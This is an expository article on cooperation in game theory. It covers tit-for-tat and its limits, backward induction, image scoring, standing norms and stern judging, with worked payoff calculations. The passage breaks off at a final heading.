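# Indirect reciprocity and feigned irrationality as ways to cooperate beyond tit-for-tat

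## Tit-for-tat and the situations it cannot handle

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its oldest problems is why anyone would give up money or effort to help somebody else when they would be better off keeping it. The best-known answer is that two people who expect to deal with each other again can each make their help depend on whether the other helped before. The simplest rule for doing this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying whatever the partner did last.

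Tit-for-tat works in fewer situations than its fame suggests. It can fail when strangers trade only once, when both sides know the date a contract ends, when people misread each other, or when two parties both want a deal but disagree over its terms. Two other mechanisms can help in some of these cases. One is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, so the reward for a kindness comes from third parties. The other is to commit, or pretend to have committed, to a course that looks irrational, such as refusing every offer below some figure, so that the other side cooperates or gives way.

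### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the same game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later illustrated the game with a story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same terms. Each prisoner gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both get longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

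The donation game is a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma with only two parameters. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse and pay nothing. In this example, b = 3 and c = 1, and two players simultaneously decide whether to help each other. Helping is cooperating, and refusing is defecting.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **You help** | you 2, partner 2 | you −1, partner 3 |
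| **You refuse** | you 3, partner −1 | you 0, partner 0 |

In either column, refusing earns you exactly 1 more. So both players refuse and get 0, although they could have gotten 2 each. Mutual refusal is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

### Why meeting again changes the answer

Suppose that after every round the same two players meet again with probability w, and that your partner plays tit-for-tat. (One can also read w as a discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one, without changing the arithmetic.) If you always help, you earn 2 in each round, and since the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), your expected total is 2/(1 − w). If you always refuse, you earn 3 in the first round and 0 after that. Helping earns more when 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3. If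 you refuse once and then go back to helping, you get 3 now and −1 in the next round while your partner retaliates, compared with 2 in each of those rounds for steady help, and the break-even point is again 1/3. For any cost c and benefit b, the condition is w > c/b.

Treating a partner according to how that partner treated you is called direct reciprocity. It owes much of its fame to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited people to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Tit-for-tat won against about 14 entries, then won again in a second tournament with 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the replays, but the field favored cooperative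 rules like it. Entrants knew who had won the first tournament, many of them wrote programs that resembled the winner, and the average cooperation rate was 75%. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, the best of Axelrod's original entries finished sixteenth, and it was not tit-for-tat.

Two players who both use tit-for-tat are in Nash equilibrium if w is high enough, but their threat to retaliate is not fully credible. Suppose your partner unexpectedly refuses once. Under tit-for-tat, you retaliate, your partner copies your retaliation, and the two of you take turns refusing. With these numbers, you would earn more by letting the first refusal go whenever w is above one third, which is the same condition that makes cooperation worthwhile. Tit-for-tat therefore generally fails a stricter test that game theorists use to rule out empty threats, called subgame perfect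 equilibrium. This test requires strategies to be best replies to each other at every point the game could reach, including points reached only by mistake.

Biologists ask whether a rare newcomer with a different strategy can invade a population in which everyone uses the same one. If none can, the strategy is evolutionarily stable. Tit-for-tat players resist a lone defector when w exceeds c/b. They have no defence against players who always help, because those players earn just as much among them and can multiply by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, describes cooperation as never fully stable and attributes its usual collapse to this drift towards leniency. But his simulations gave more favourable results than most. In populations of 1,000 where new strategies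 kept appearing, a diverse mix of strategies slowed the drift and donation games reached the highest possible payoff.

According to the folk theorem, when players care enough about the future, almost any pattern that gives both of them more than mutual refusal can be an equilibrium. These patterns include steady help and lopsided arrangements. Permanent refusal is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Rasmusen (1992) showed that even requiring a perfect equilibrium rules out virtually no behaviour that could be observed over a finite stretch of an endless game.

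### Partners who never meet again

If w, the probability that two players meet again, is zero, a tit-for-tat player helps everyone once and never gets to respond to defection. Each defector gains b = 3, and the helper loses c = 1. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat cannot sustain cooperation if w is below one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two everyday patterns that people have explained by the chance of meeting again: people are more courteous in villages than in big cities, and customers tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

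Direct reciprocity also requires both sides to be able to help. A motorist who stops for a stranded stranger may be helping someone who has nothing to give back, now or later, and a higher probability of meeting again (w) would not change that.

Indirect reciprocity remedies this failure because the helper doesn't need to meet the same person again, as long as future partners find out what the helper did. In its simplest form, image scoring, people help those who have helped others.

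### A known last round

If both players know they will meet exactly ten times, backward induction solves the game by working backward from the last round.

1. In round 10 there is no future to protect. Refusing is better by 1 whatever the partner does, so both refuse.
2. In round 9 both players know that round 10 will bring refusal no matter what happens now. Help in round 9 buys nothing, so both refuse.
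3. The same reasoning applies to round 8, then to round 7, and so on back to round 1.

In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, every player always refuses to help, so each ends with 0 instead of the 20 they would have earned if everyone had always helped.

Each step is valid, but the premises are strong. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. They must remain certain even after seeing behavior that contradicts it. A player whose partner has helped eight times in a row must still expect a refusal in the ninth round.

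People often cooperate in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, although backward induction predicts that they will defect from the first round. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) pooled earlier experiments, added a new one, and found that the game's parameters significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. The parameters would make no difference if everyone reasoned backward from the end. In the longest test, *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games each over twenty weekdays. On the first day, more than 80% cooperated in the opening round. The typical first defection moved earlier for about a week, as backward induction would predict, and then stabilized. About 40% of the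 players continued to cooperate until their partner defected, and from the second day on they earned clearly less than the others as a result.

In 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues proved that rational players may cooperate for most of a finite game if each thinks there is some chance that the other is a tit-for-tat player by nature. A rough calculation with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why. Suppose your partner in a ten-round game plays tit-for-tat with probability p and otherwise refuses every time. If you refuse throughout, you earn 3 from the tit-for-tat player and 0 from the refuser. You could instead help in round 1, keep helping as long as your partner does, and refuse in round 10. That earns 21 from the tit-for-tat player (nine rounds at 2 and one at 3) and loses 1 against the refuser. The second plan earns more on average if p is above 1/19, a little over 5%.

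Players' doubt about what kind of opponent they face is the remedy for a known last round. It also gives a perfectly rational player a reason to imitate a stubborn one.

### Mistakes

Two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Ben, are cooperating until Ann accidentally fails to help in round 5. In round 6 Ben refuses to help in return, while Ann helps because Ben helped in round 5. In round 7 they swap roles. From then on each gets 3 in one round and −1 in the next, an average of 1 instead of the 2 they got before, until another accident either restores cooperation or leads to mutual refusal. In a long enough game the average settles at 1 for any error rate above zero and below one half, though this takes longer when errors are rare.

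When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of all moves at random in Axelrod's second tournament, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat no longer came first. One of the entries that finished above it was a more elaborate version of tit-for-tat with a routine for breaking out of alternating defections.

Generous tit-for-tat, the standard repair, always answers help with help, but after a refusal it still helps with some probability g. A partner who refuses saves 1 today but lowers the chance of being helped in the next round from 1 to g, an expected loss of 3 × (1 − g). Refusing stays unattractive as long as that loss is at least 1, so g can be as high as two thirds, or 1 − c/b in general for long games. A higher g would invite exploitation. At g = 2/3, a slip like Ann's triggers an average of half a retaliatory refusal before both players help again. As errors become rarer,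 the payoff climbs back towards 2.

Direct reciprocity can therefore recover from mistakes without relying on reputation or feigned irrationality. Mistakes are a worse problem under indirect reciprocity, where one person's misreading can affect how third parties treat someone.

### Disputes over how to divide a gain

Tit-for-tat relies on both players agreeing on which moves count as cooperation. Suppose Ann helps in every round and Ben helps in three rounds out of four, because he thinks his help is worth more or his costs are higher. Ann averages 1.25 and Ben 2.25. Both are far better off than with no help at all, so by the folk theorem this arrangement can be an equilibrium between patient players. So can the reverse arrangement and the even split of 2 each. If Ann plays tit-for-tat, she refuses to help after each round Ben skips. Ben believes he is keeping to fair terms, so he sees her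 refusal as the first offence and refuses in return. Generosity can end a similar quarrel that starts with a mistake, but it doesn't resolve this one, because Ann would be accepting Ben's terms if she forgave him every fourth round.

Tit-for-tat also does badly in games where players would earn more by taking turns. Suppose two people benefit from a chore that only one of them needs to do. The one who does it gets 2 and the other gets 3. If both turn up, they get in each other's way and earn 1 each, and if neither does, they get 0. Two tit-for-tat players both turn up every round and earn 1 each, while taking turns would earn each of them an average of 2.5. Nowak simulated how strategies evolve in games like this. When players could remember only the previous round, those who held out for the better role displaced those who settled clashes at random, and the population got stuck below the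 best payoff. Populations whose players could remember two rounds reached the maximum.

Repetition can settle a dispute when people can take turns getting what they want, but it does little for a one-off bargain such as the sale of a house. There, a player may gain by seeming unable to accept less than a certain share, since the other side must then concede that share or get nothing. Feigned irrationality is best suited to such bargains, but it is riskier than the other remedies because there is no deal if both sides try it with incompatible demands.

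### Two senses of reputation

Both mechanisms run on something that people call reputation, but the word covers two different things.

Indirect reciprocity depends on a player's *standing record*, which is what others know or say about the player's past conduct, often reduced to "good" or "bad". A *reputation for a type* is the probability others assign to a player being a certain type, such as one who never gives way. Game theorists call a player who is bound to a fixed plan regardless of payoff a commitment type, and one who maximises their own payoff a rational type. In feigned irrationality, a rational type tries to pass for a commitment type.

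Past behaviour is evidence of both a player's record and a player's type, but the same act can affect these two kinds of reputation very differently. Most people would still say that a merchant who has delivered a thousand orders and missed one has a good record. But a negotiator whom everyone believes incapable of accepting less than 3 out of 4 loses that reputation entirely by accepting 2 once, because a player of that type would never do it. A good record is also a record of treating others decently, whereas the type that gains most in a negotiation may be one that nobody would call good.

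A player can have a belief about a partner without a record of that partner's past games. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the players were anonymous and changed partners after every game, so nobody carried a record from one game to the next. They could still form a belief about the kinds of people in the pool. Four in ten were stubbornly cooperative, and expecting to meet such players gave the rest a reason to cooperate in the early rounds.

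## Image scoring, or helping those who have helped others

The idea that third parties might repay a kindness goes back to a 1971 article by the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, which also made direct reciprocity a standard explanation of altruism. Trivers noticed that someone who receives help may then help a third party, and suggested that natural selection could favor such "generalised altruism" in groups where many individuals interact. The zoologist Richard Alexander developed the idea in two books, in 1979 and 1987, and coined the term indirect reciprocity. Sigmund (2013), in *The basis of morality*, quotes Alexander's claim that "moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity".

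Alexander described two ways a helper might be repaid. Help can travel in a circle, so that A helps B, B helps C, and C helps A. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled such circles in 1989 and found them fragile, because anyone who drops out breaks the circle. Alternatively, C sees A help B and later helps A. Alexander expected A and C to keep dealing with each other, so that watching others would mainly help people choose partners for direct reciprocity. But A and C need never meet again, because D can reward C for helping A. D needs to have seen that help or heard about it, often through gossip. Sigmund repeats a colleague's remark that indirect reciprocity requires a name, whereas direct reciprocity requires a face.

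### The 1998 model

In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) turned this idea into a model simple enough to simulate. Each generation runs as follows.

1. Every player starts life with an image score of 0, which everyone else can see.
2. Chance picks one player as donor and another as recipient for a single donation game.
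3. Helping raises the donor's score by 1 and refusing lowers it by 1. The recipient's score stays the same.
4. Each player has a threshold k, inherited from a parent, and helps only recipients whose score is at least k.
5. After a fixed number of meetings, players leave offspring in proportion to the payoffs they have collected. The offspring inherit the threshold but not the score.

Scores ran from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helped everyone and a player with k = +6 helped nobody. A player with k = 0 helped newcomers and anyone who had helped at least as often as they had refused.

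In the first simulation, 100 players with random thresholds had 125 meetings per generation, or 2.5 each on average, and a donor lost a tenth of what the recipient gained. Hardly anyone met the same partner twice, so direct reciprocity could not have produced the cooperation. After 166 generations every surviving player had k = 0, the strictest threshold at which a player still helps newcomers.

That outcome did not last once Nowak and Sigmund let one child in a thousand adopt a random new threshold. Cooperation then rose and fell in endless cycles. Discriminating players drove out defectors, players who helped almost anyone gradually replaced the discriminating ones, and defectors returned to exploit them. When Nowak and Sigmund removed unconditional helpers from the simulation, cooperation lasted much longer.

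Group size also affected cooperation when players saw only some of the meetings. In another set of simulations, an average of ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each meeting. Players with cooperative thresholds (k of 0 or less) made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are half of a group of 20 but a tenth of a group of 100, so a defector in a larger group is more likely to meet someone who doesn't know about the defection.

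### How much people need to know

Nowak and Sigmund then simplified the model until they could solve it on paper. In this version, a player is good if they helped the last time they were the donor, and bad if they refused. A donor knows the recipient's record with probability q. Discriminators refuse recipients they know to be bad and help everyone else, including those whose record they don't know.

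Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and it is your turn to give. Refusing saves you c, but it leaves you with a bad record until your next turn as donor, when you can repair it by helping. If you are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round of a long life, you will need help once, on average, before that turn comes. The person who could help you knows your record with probability q, and in that case you lose b. So refusing costs you q × b on average, and helping pays if

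q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, helping is worthwhile only if the probability of knowing a partner's record exceeds one third. If it is one half, refusing saves you 1 but loses you an expected 1.5. If it is one quarter, refusing loses you an expected 0.75, so you do better by refusing.

This condition has the same form as tit-for-tat's, w > c/b, but replaces the chance that you meet the same partner again with the chance that your next partner knows what you did. Nowak and Sigmund compare it to Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to help relatives if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b.

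Shorter lives make the requirement stricter, because some players die before a bad record can hurt them. The average number of rounds must then exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 2 rounds if everybody knows every record, 5 if q is 0.5, and 11 if q is 0.4.

Discriminators must also be common, since only they punish defectors. When lives are long, their share of the population must exceed c/(bq), which is two thirds when q is one half. A lone discriminator's strategy would not spread in a population of defectors. The rule q > c/b therefore describes when an established practice can hold off defectors, but does not explain how the practice could have started.

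### The unjustly blamed punisher

A donor's gain from helping is qb − c regardless of the recipient's record, so a self-interested donor who finds it worthwhile to help people with good records should help people with bad records too.

Image scoring "cannot distinguish punitive defection against a bad recipient from exploitation of a good one" (*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, 2026). Suppose Ann meets Dan, who has never helped anyone. She refuses him, as a discriminator should, and her own record turns bad. Ben hears only that Ann refused somebody, so he refuses her, and his record turns bad too. With b = 3, c = 1 and everyone informed, Ann saves 1 by refusing Dan but can expect to lose 3.

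Ann would have done better to help Dan and protect her score. But if everyone reasoned that way, nobody would punish defectors. Nowak and Sigmund simulated donors who looked only at their own score, and they cooperated less than 0.1% of the time.

If nobody makes mistakes and there are no defectors, discriminators never refuse anyone. They therefore earn exactly as much as indiscriminate helpers, whose numbers can grow by chance, much as unconditional helpers drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. What happens when a defector appears depends on how many indiscriminate helpers there are by then. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and everyone lives for exactly two rounds, giving once and receiving once in each. Defectors die out at once if more than two thirds of the population discriminates, but take over if less than half does.

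When discriminators make up between one half and two thirds of the population, defectors spread at first, but they also raise the share of discriminators among the players they exploit until the defectors die out. This leaves the population better protected than before, so frequent small invasions can keep it safe. Defectors have their best chance when they turn up rarely, because the share of discriminators has had time to drift below one half.

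Mistakes turn this slow drift into steady pressure. Information about players' records deters defectors, but it also spreads the damage from accidents. If everyone is a discriminator, 5% of intended help fails to arrive, and donors know the recipient's record half the time, about 90% of players have a good record at any moment. If donors know it nine times out of ten, that falls to 66%. If they always know it, each failure sets off a chain of refusals, and eventually nobody helps anyone.

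In the half-informed population, a discriminator who has one turn to give and one to receive earns an average of 1.81. An indiscriminate helper who makes the same slips earns 1.83, because the benefit of a better reputation is slightly larger than what the discriminator saves by refusing to help. Selection now favors indiscriminate helpers, and once there are enough of them, defectors can invade.

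Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, concluded that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) had already raised similar doubts, and *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) still cites both papers for the objection. Both pairs of researchers preferred a rule that lets a donor refuse a bad recipient without blame. Cooperation is evolutionarily stable under standing, the version of this rule that Panchanathan and Boyd studied.

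### Replies that keep the simple score

Nowak and Sigmund knew about standing in 1998. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed it in 1986, and they thought it a good approximation to how human communities work. They defended image scoring because it requires people to know less. To know whether Ann's refusal was justified, an observer must know Dan's record, which may depend on the record of whoever Dan refused, and so on. An observer who gets any of this wrong may blame Ann for a justified refusal. Sigmund still doubted in 2013 that people normally have enough information for such judgments.

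Several changes to the model can keep image scoring from collapsing. One is to let donors consider their own score as well as the recipient's. Nowak and Sigmund simulated donors who helped anyone with a good enough score, and anyone at all when their own score was low. These donors could restore their score after punishing someone by refusing to help, and between 70% and 80% of meetings ended in help. But unconditional defectors benefited from the indiscriminate help and were the most common single strategy.

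Another solution is to let people choose whom they help. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, chance assigns each donor a recipient, so a donor can punish Dan only by publicly refusing to help him. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let donors give to anyone in their group or to nobody. A donor could then pass over Dan and help someone better without losing reputation. Random pairing produced the familiar cycles, while partner choice produced almost the maximum possible cooperation. Partner choice fits hiring or online shopping better than it fits a motorist who comes across one stranded stranger.

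People deal with both friends and strangers. In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) studied players who use tit-for-tat with a few neighbors and image scoring with everyone else, where both kinds of act affect a player's public reputation. An indiscriminate helper does worse than its neighbors, who receive steady help, build good records by returning it, and give up nothing for strangers with bad records. A defector's neighbors refuse to help it in return, so neither side gains from the other, but the neighbors earn more from strangers because they have better records.

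Indiscriminate helpers can invade when players deal with their neighbors too rarely, and defectors can invade when they do so too often. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that for most parameter values, a range in between keeps out both. If each player has one neighbor, 10% of attempts to help fail, and 10% of acts are misjudged, such a range exists whenever b/c exceeds about 1.4. The range shrinks as neighborhoods grow and can disappear. The researchers tested the combination only against players who always help or always refuse, and they assumed that everyone agrees on each player's reputation.

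### Generous scoring

A model that covers both direct and indirect reciprocity offers another remedy for the flaw in image scoring, one that requires no neighbors and no knowledge of the recipient's record. Each player privately labels every other player good or bad and helps the good ones. A player who relies on direct reciprocity changes a label only after dealing with that person, while one who relies on indirect reciprocity also changes it after watching that person deal with others. A player can also do something in between, taking account of only some of what they see.

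*Generous scoring* extends generous tit-for-tat to every interaction a player sees. The player labels anyone who helps as good, and still labels anyone who refuses as good with probability g.

The right amount of forgiveness depends on how often observers mistake help for refusal or the reverse. Call that error rate e. In a large population, an observer labels a helper good with probability (1 − e) + eg, and a refuser with probability e + (1 − e)g. The difference is (1 − 2e)(1 − g). This is how much more likely you are to get help next time if you help now, so helping is worth b(1 − 2e)(1 − g) to you and costs c. The two are equal when

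g = 1 − c/(b(1 − 2e)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, g is two thirds, the same as for generous tit-for-tat. If observers are wrong 10% of the time, g falls to 58%. Errors make helping and refusing harder to tell apart, so observers must be a little stricter to keep the reward for helping at 1.

At exactly this value of g, what Ann saves by refusing Dan equals what she later loses from the blame, so she can punish him without a net loss. Generous scoring is also a Nash equilibrium, since no player can gain by switching to another strategy, however complicated. But players also gain nothing by punishing defectors, so indiscriminate helpers do just as well, and selection doesn't stop them from drifting in.

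Generous scoring can sustain cooperation between people who rarely meet. Generous tit-for-tat needs w, the chance that the same two players meet again, to be at least c/b. In a population of n players, generous scoring needs it to be at least

c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2e)b − c)).

With 50 players, b = 3, c = 1 and a 10% error rate, this comes to about 1.4%, compared with 33% for generous tit-for-tat. Using other people's experience widens the range of conditions that can sustain cooperation as long as e is below (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third here. Above that, players do better to rely only on their own experience. This comparison assumes that people never misread their own interactions. If they misread those as often as other people's, indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation wherever direct reciprocity can, and mixing the two kinds of information does not extend the range.

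It is harder to say whether cooperation would evolve, because universal refusal is also an equilibrium. In simulations where players copy successful strategies, indirect reciprocity produces more cooperation when people interact only a few times. When they interact without end, direct reciprocity produces more, even if observers make no mistakes. The results differ because of how easily a few cooperators can spread in a population of defectors. Two tit-for-tat players can cooperate with each other no matter how they treat everyone else, but two scorers mark each other down whenever they see each other refuse defectors.

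Frequent experimentation with new strategies hurts indirect reciprocity for a similar reason, since scorers do well only when most people around them are also scorers. When the simulated players can choose which information to use, they mostly refuse to help if they rarely meet and reports are unreliable. They rely on others' experience when reports are accurate and they meet moderately often, and on their own experience when they meet often and reports are unreliable.

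### When a bad record invites exploitation

In all these models, the worst that can happen to people with bad records is that nobody helps them. In some communities, others can also harm them without being punished. On Yasawa, a small island in Fiji, villagers gather at least weekly to clean the village, put up communal buildings or prepare feasts. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich report in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation* that when the rare person keeps failing to contribute, gossip damages their reputation, and then someone, often a neighbor with an old grudge, steals their crops. The village would normally investigate a theft, but it ignores one when the victim has a bad reputation. In experiments, the same villagers generally refuse to pay to punish anyone.

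Bhui and colleagues call this negative indirect reciprocity and model it with two kinds of encounter. In a theft game, a player can gain t by stealing from someone, who loses d. Stealing ruins the thief's reputation if the victim is in good standing and has no effect on it if the victim is in bad standing. Nobody notices a player who leaves others alone. In a contribution game, a player can contribute c to something of public benefit and gain a good reputation. A fraction ρ of encounters are contribution games, and the rest are theft games.

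Suppose that almost everyone contributes and robs only people with bad reputations, and that people rarely make mistakes. A player who never contributes and robs everyone saves c in each contribution game and gains t in each theft game, but always has a bad reputation and so keeps losing d to others. Honest players do better if

(1 − ρ)(d − t) > ρc.

With d = 3, t = 1 and c = 1, this holds as long as fewer than two thirds of encounters are contribution games. For these numbers, the same limit keeps out players who contribute but rob everyone, who could otherwise contribute often enough to restore their reputations before victims could retaliate. When contribution games are very rare, it is enough that theft hurts the victim more than it benefits the thief.

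The negative version is therefore easiest to sustain when theft is wasteful and tempting opportunities for it are common. It also avoids the blamed punisher problem, because robbing Dan earns Ann 1 and doesn't hurt her reputation. This is partly because the reputation rule takes the victim's record into account, as standing does. Under image scoring, the theft would hurt Ann's reputation.

Leaving a neighbor's crops alone has the payoffs of a donation game, since a person gives up t and spares the neighbor d. But observers have to notice less in this negative version, because a bad reputation comes from theft, which people can see. In the usual donation game it comes from doing nothing, so everyone must agree on who had an opportunity to help and passed it up. Bhui and colleagues argue that this difference makes negative reciprocity a plausible starting point for human cooperation, before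 people had shared ideas about who owed what to whom. Their model shows that cooperation could have started this way, but the Yasawan case comes from a community that already has elaborate norms.

Condemning people for failing to contribute makes the arrangement less stable. Persistent defectors already have the worst reputation possible, so the extra blame falls on honest contributors whom others mistake for shirkers. The condition above does not include the contribution's value to the public, so people who fear for their crops will give up c for a useful public good, but also for a custom that benefits nobody or does harm.

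## Social norms that judge an action by its context

Under image scoring, Ann's reputation suffers as much when she refuses to help Dan, who never helps anyone, as when she refuses someone who helps everyone. Observers could avoid this by checking Dan's reputation before they judge Ann. Robert Sugden's idea of standing works this way, though Nowak and Sigmund thought it required people to know too much. Standing is one of a few rules that can keep cooperation stable even when people make mistakes.

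Each of these social norms has two parts. The assessment rule determines which acts give a donor a good or bad reputation, and the action rule determines whom a donor helps.

### How much observers take into account

Researchers classify norms by the information that observers use. Under a first-order norm, such as image scoring, observers consider only what the donor did. Under a second-order norm, they also consider the recipient's reputation, so they can distinguish refusing to help someone with a bad reputation from refusing to help someone with a good one. Under a third-order norm, they also consider the donor's reputation before the action, and they may excuse a well-regarded donor for something they would condemn in a donor with a bad reputation.

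The number of possible norms grows quickly with their order. If people can only be good or bad and can only help or refuse, a first-order assessment rule must judge two cases, which makes 4 possible rules. A second-order rule must judge four cases, which makes 16, and a third-order rule must judge eight, which makes 256. A donor who considers both reputations has 16 possible action rules, so there are 256 × 16 = 4,096 third-order norms. Many of these are the same norm with the labels "good" and "bad" swapped. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, count 2,080 distinct norms.

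Context helps observers judge refusals fairly, but it also gives them more chances to make mistakes. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) notes that this may make higher-order norms more vulnerable to noise, and that their stability depends heavily on accurate information about recipients.

### The leading eight

In 2004 and 2006 the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa published a search through all the third-order norms. They assumed that everyone in a population follows the same norm and agrees on everyone's reputation, and that people sometimes make mistakes. They looked for norms under which almost everybody helps and nobody can do better by switching to another action rule. Eight norms met both conditions, and researchers call them the leading eight. When errors are rare, all eight are stable if b is larger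 than c.

The eight norms agree on most cases:

| Donor | Recipient | What the donor should do | Donor's new reputation after helping | Donor's new reputation after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuse | Depends on the norm | Good |
| Bad | Good | Help | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Depends on the norm | Depends on the norm | Depends on the norm |

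Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, sum up what they have in common in four principles.

1. Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
2. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
3. Good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good.
4. Bad donors can become good again by helping a good recipient.

Cooperation depends on good donors refusing to help bad recipients. In a population where almost everyone is good, nearly all the help a person gets comes from good donors. If those donors helped bad people too, a bad reputation would have no consequences and nobody would have a reason to avoid one. Refusing a bad recipient also must not harm the donor's reputation, or it could start the chains of refusals that undermine image scoring.

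The principles leave three judgments open. Each can be either good or bad, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms.

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | What a bad donor should do with a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
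| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by c, so a bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping restores the donor's good reputation and refusing doesn't.

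### Simple standing, consistent standing and stern judging

Suppose Ann is good and Dan is bad. If Ann refuses to help Dan, she stays good under all eight norms, whereas under image scoring her reputation would suffer. The norms differ on what happens if she helps him. Under simple standing she stays good, because observers see nothing wrong with helping a bad person. Under consistent standing and stern judging she becomes bad, because she has rewarded someone who doesn't deserve it.

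Ben's case is different because he has a reputation to repair. Under simple standing, meeting Dan clears his name whatever he does. Under stern judging he has to refuse Dan, just as Ann does. Under consistent standing he has to help Dan, as he would have to help anyone he met, even though Ann would lose her good name by helping Dan.

Simple standing and stern judging are the only second-order norms among the eight, since observers who use them can ignore the donor's previous reputation. The one other well-known way to treat donors who deal with bad recipients is shunning, under which the donor becomes bad whether they help or refuse. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares shunning with stern judging, simple standing and image scoring. Because shunning violates the third principle, the share of good people settles at one half if observers assign the wrong reputation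 even occasionally and are equally likely to err in either direction. Image scoring leads to the same result if donors always know the recipient's record and refuse everyone with a bad one.

### What a good name is worth

A search can show that a norm is stable but not why, and Ohtsuki and Iwasa's results apply only when errors are rare. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives a test that works at any error rate. The test involves calculating the long-run share of people with a good reputation and the extra payoff that a good reputation eventually brings, then checking that the action rule is the best choice for every combination of donor and recipient.

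Stern judging is the simplest example. Let m be the probability that observers give a donor the opposite of the reputation the donor deserves. All observers make the same mistake, so they still agree on the donor's reputation.

Someone who follows stern judging helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, and so deserves a good reputation. If everyone follows it, the only bad people are those whom observers misjudged the last time they were donors. If observers misjudge a donor with probability m, the share of good people is therefore 1 − m, or 95% when m = 0.05.

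To find the value of a good name, compare two people who are alike except that one is good and one is bad. Call the good one's advantage V. In the next round that involves them, they are equally likely to be recipients or donors. As recipients, the good one gets b and the bad one gets nothing, and both keep their reputations, so the advantage is b + V. As donors, they meet the same kinds of people, act in the same way and earn new reputations that don't depend on their old ones, so the advantage disappears. This gives

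V = ½(b + V) + ½ × 0,

which means V = b. A good name is worth one act of help.

It remains to check whether the action rule is the best choice. A donor who helps a good recipient ends up good with probability 1 − m, and one who refuses ends up good with probability m. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good name by 1 − 2m, and it pays if

(1 − 2m)b > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 0.05, the donor gives up 1 and gains 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Cooperation would survive with a much smaller benefit, since b/c only has to exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. At m = 0.25, b/c would have to exceed 2. At m = 0.5, a reputation would carry no information, and no benefit would be large enough to sustain cooperation.

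Helping a bad recipient such as Dan reduces the donor's payoff by 1 and lowers the donor's chance of a good name from 95% to 5%, for a total loss of 3.7. Stern judging thus removes the conflict that donors face under image scoring, because the action the norm approves is always in the donor's own interest.

Glynatsi and colleagues derive a condition for stern judging that reduces to this one when assessment errors are the only kind. If donors also accidentally fail to help with probability e, and observers mistake a refusal for help with probability p, then b/c must exceed 1/((1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − p)). With all three error rates at 10%, this threshold is about 1.54. The researchers tested each of the leading eight numerically against all 15 other action rules, and the results matched their formulas.

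### Why stern judging punishes deviators harder

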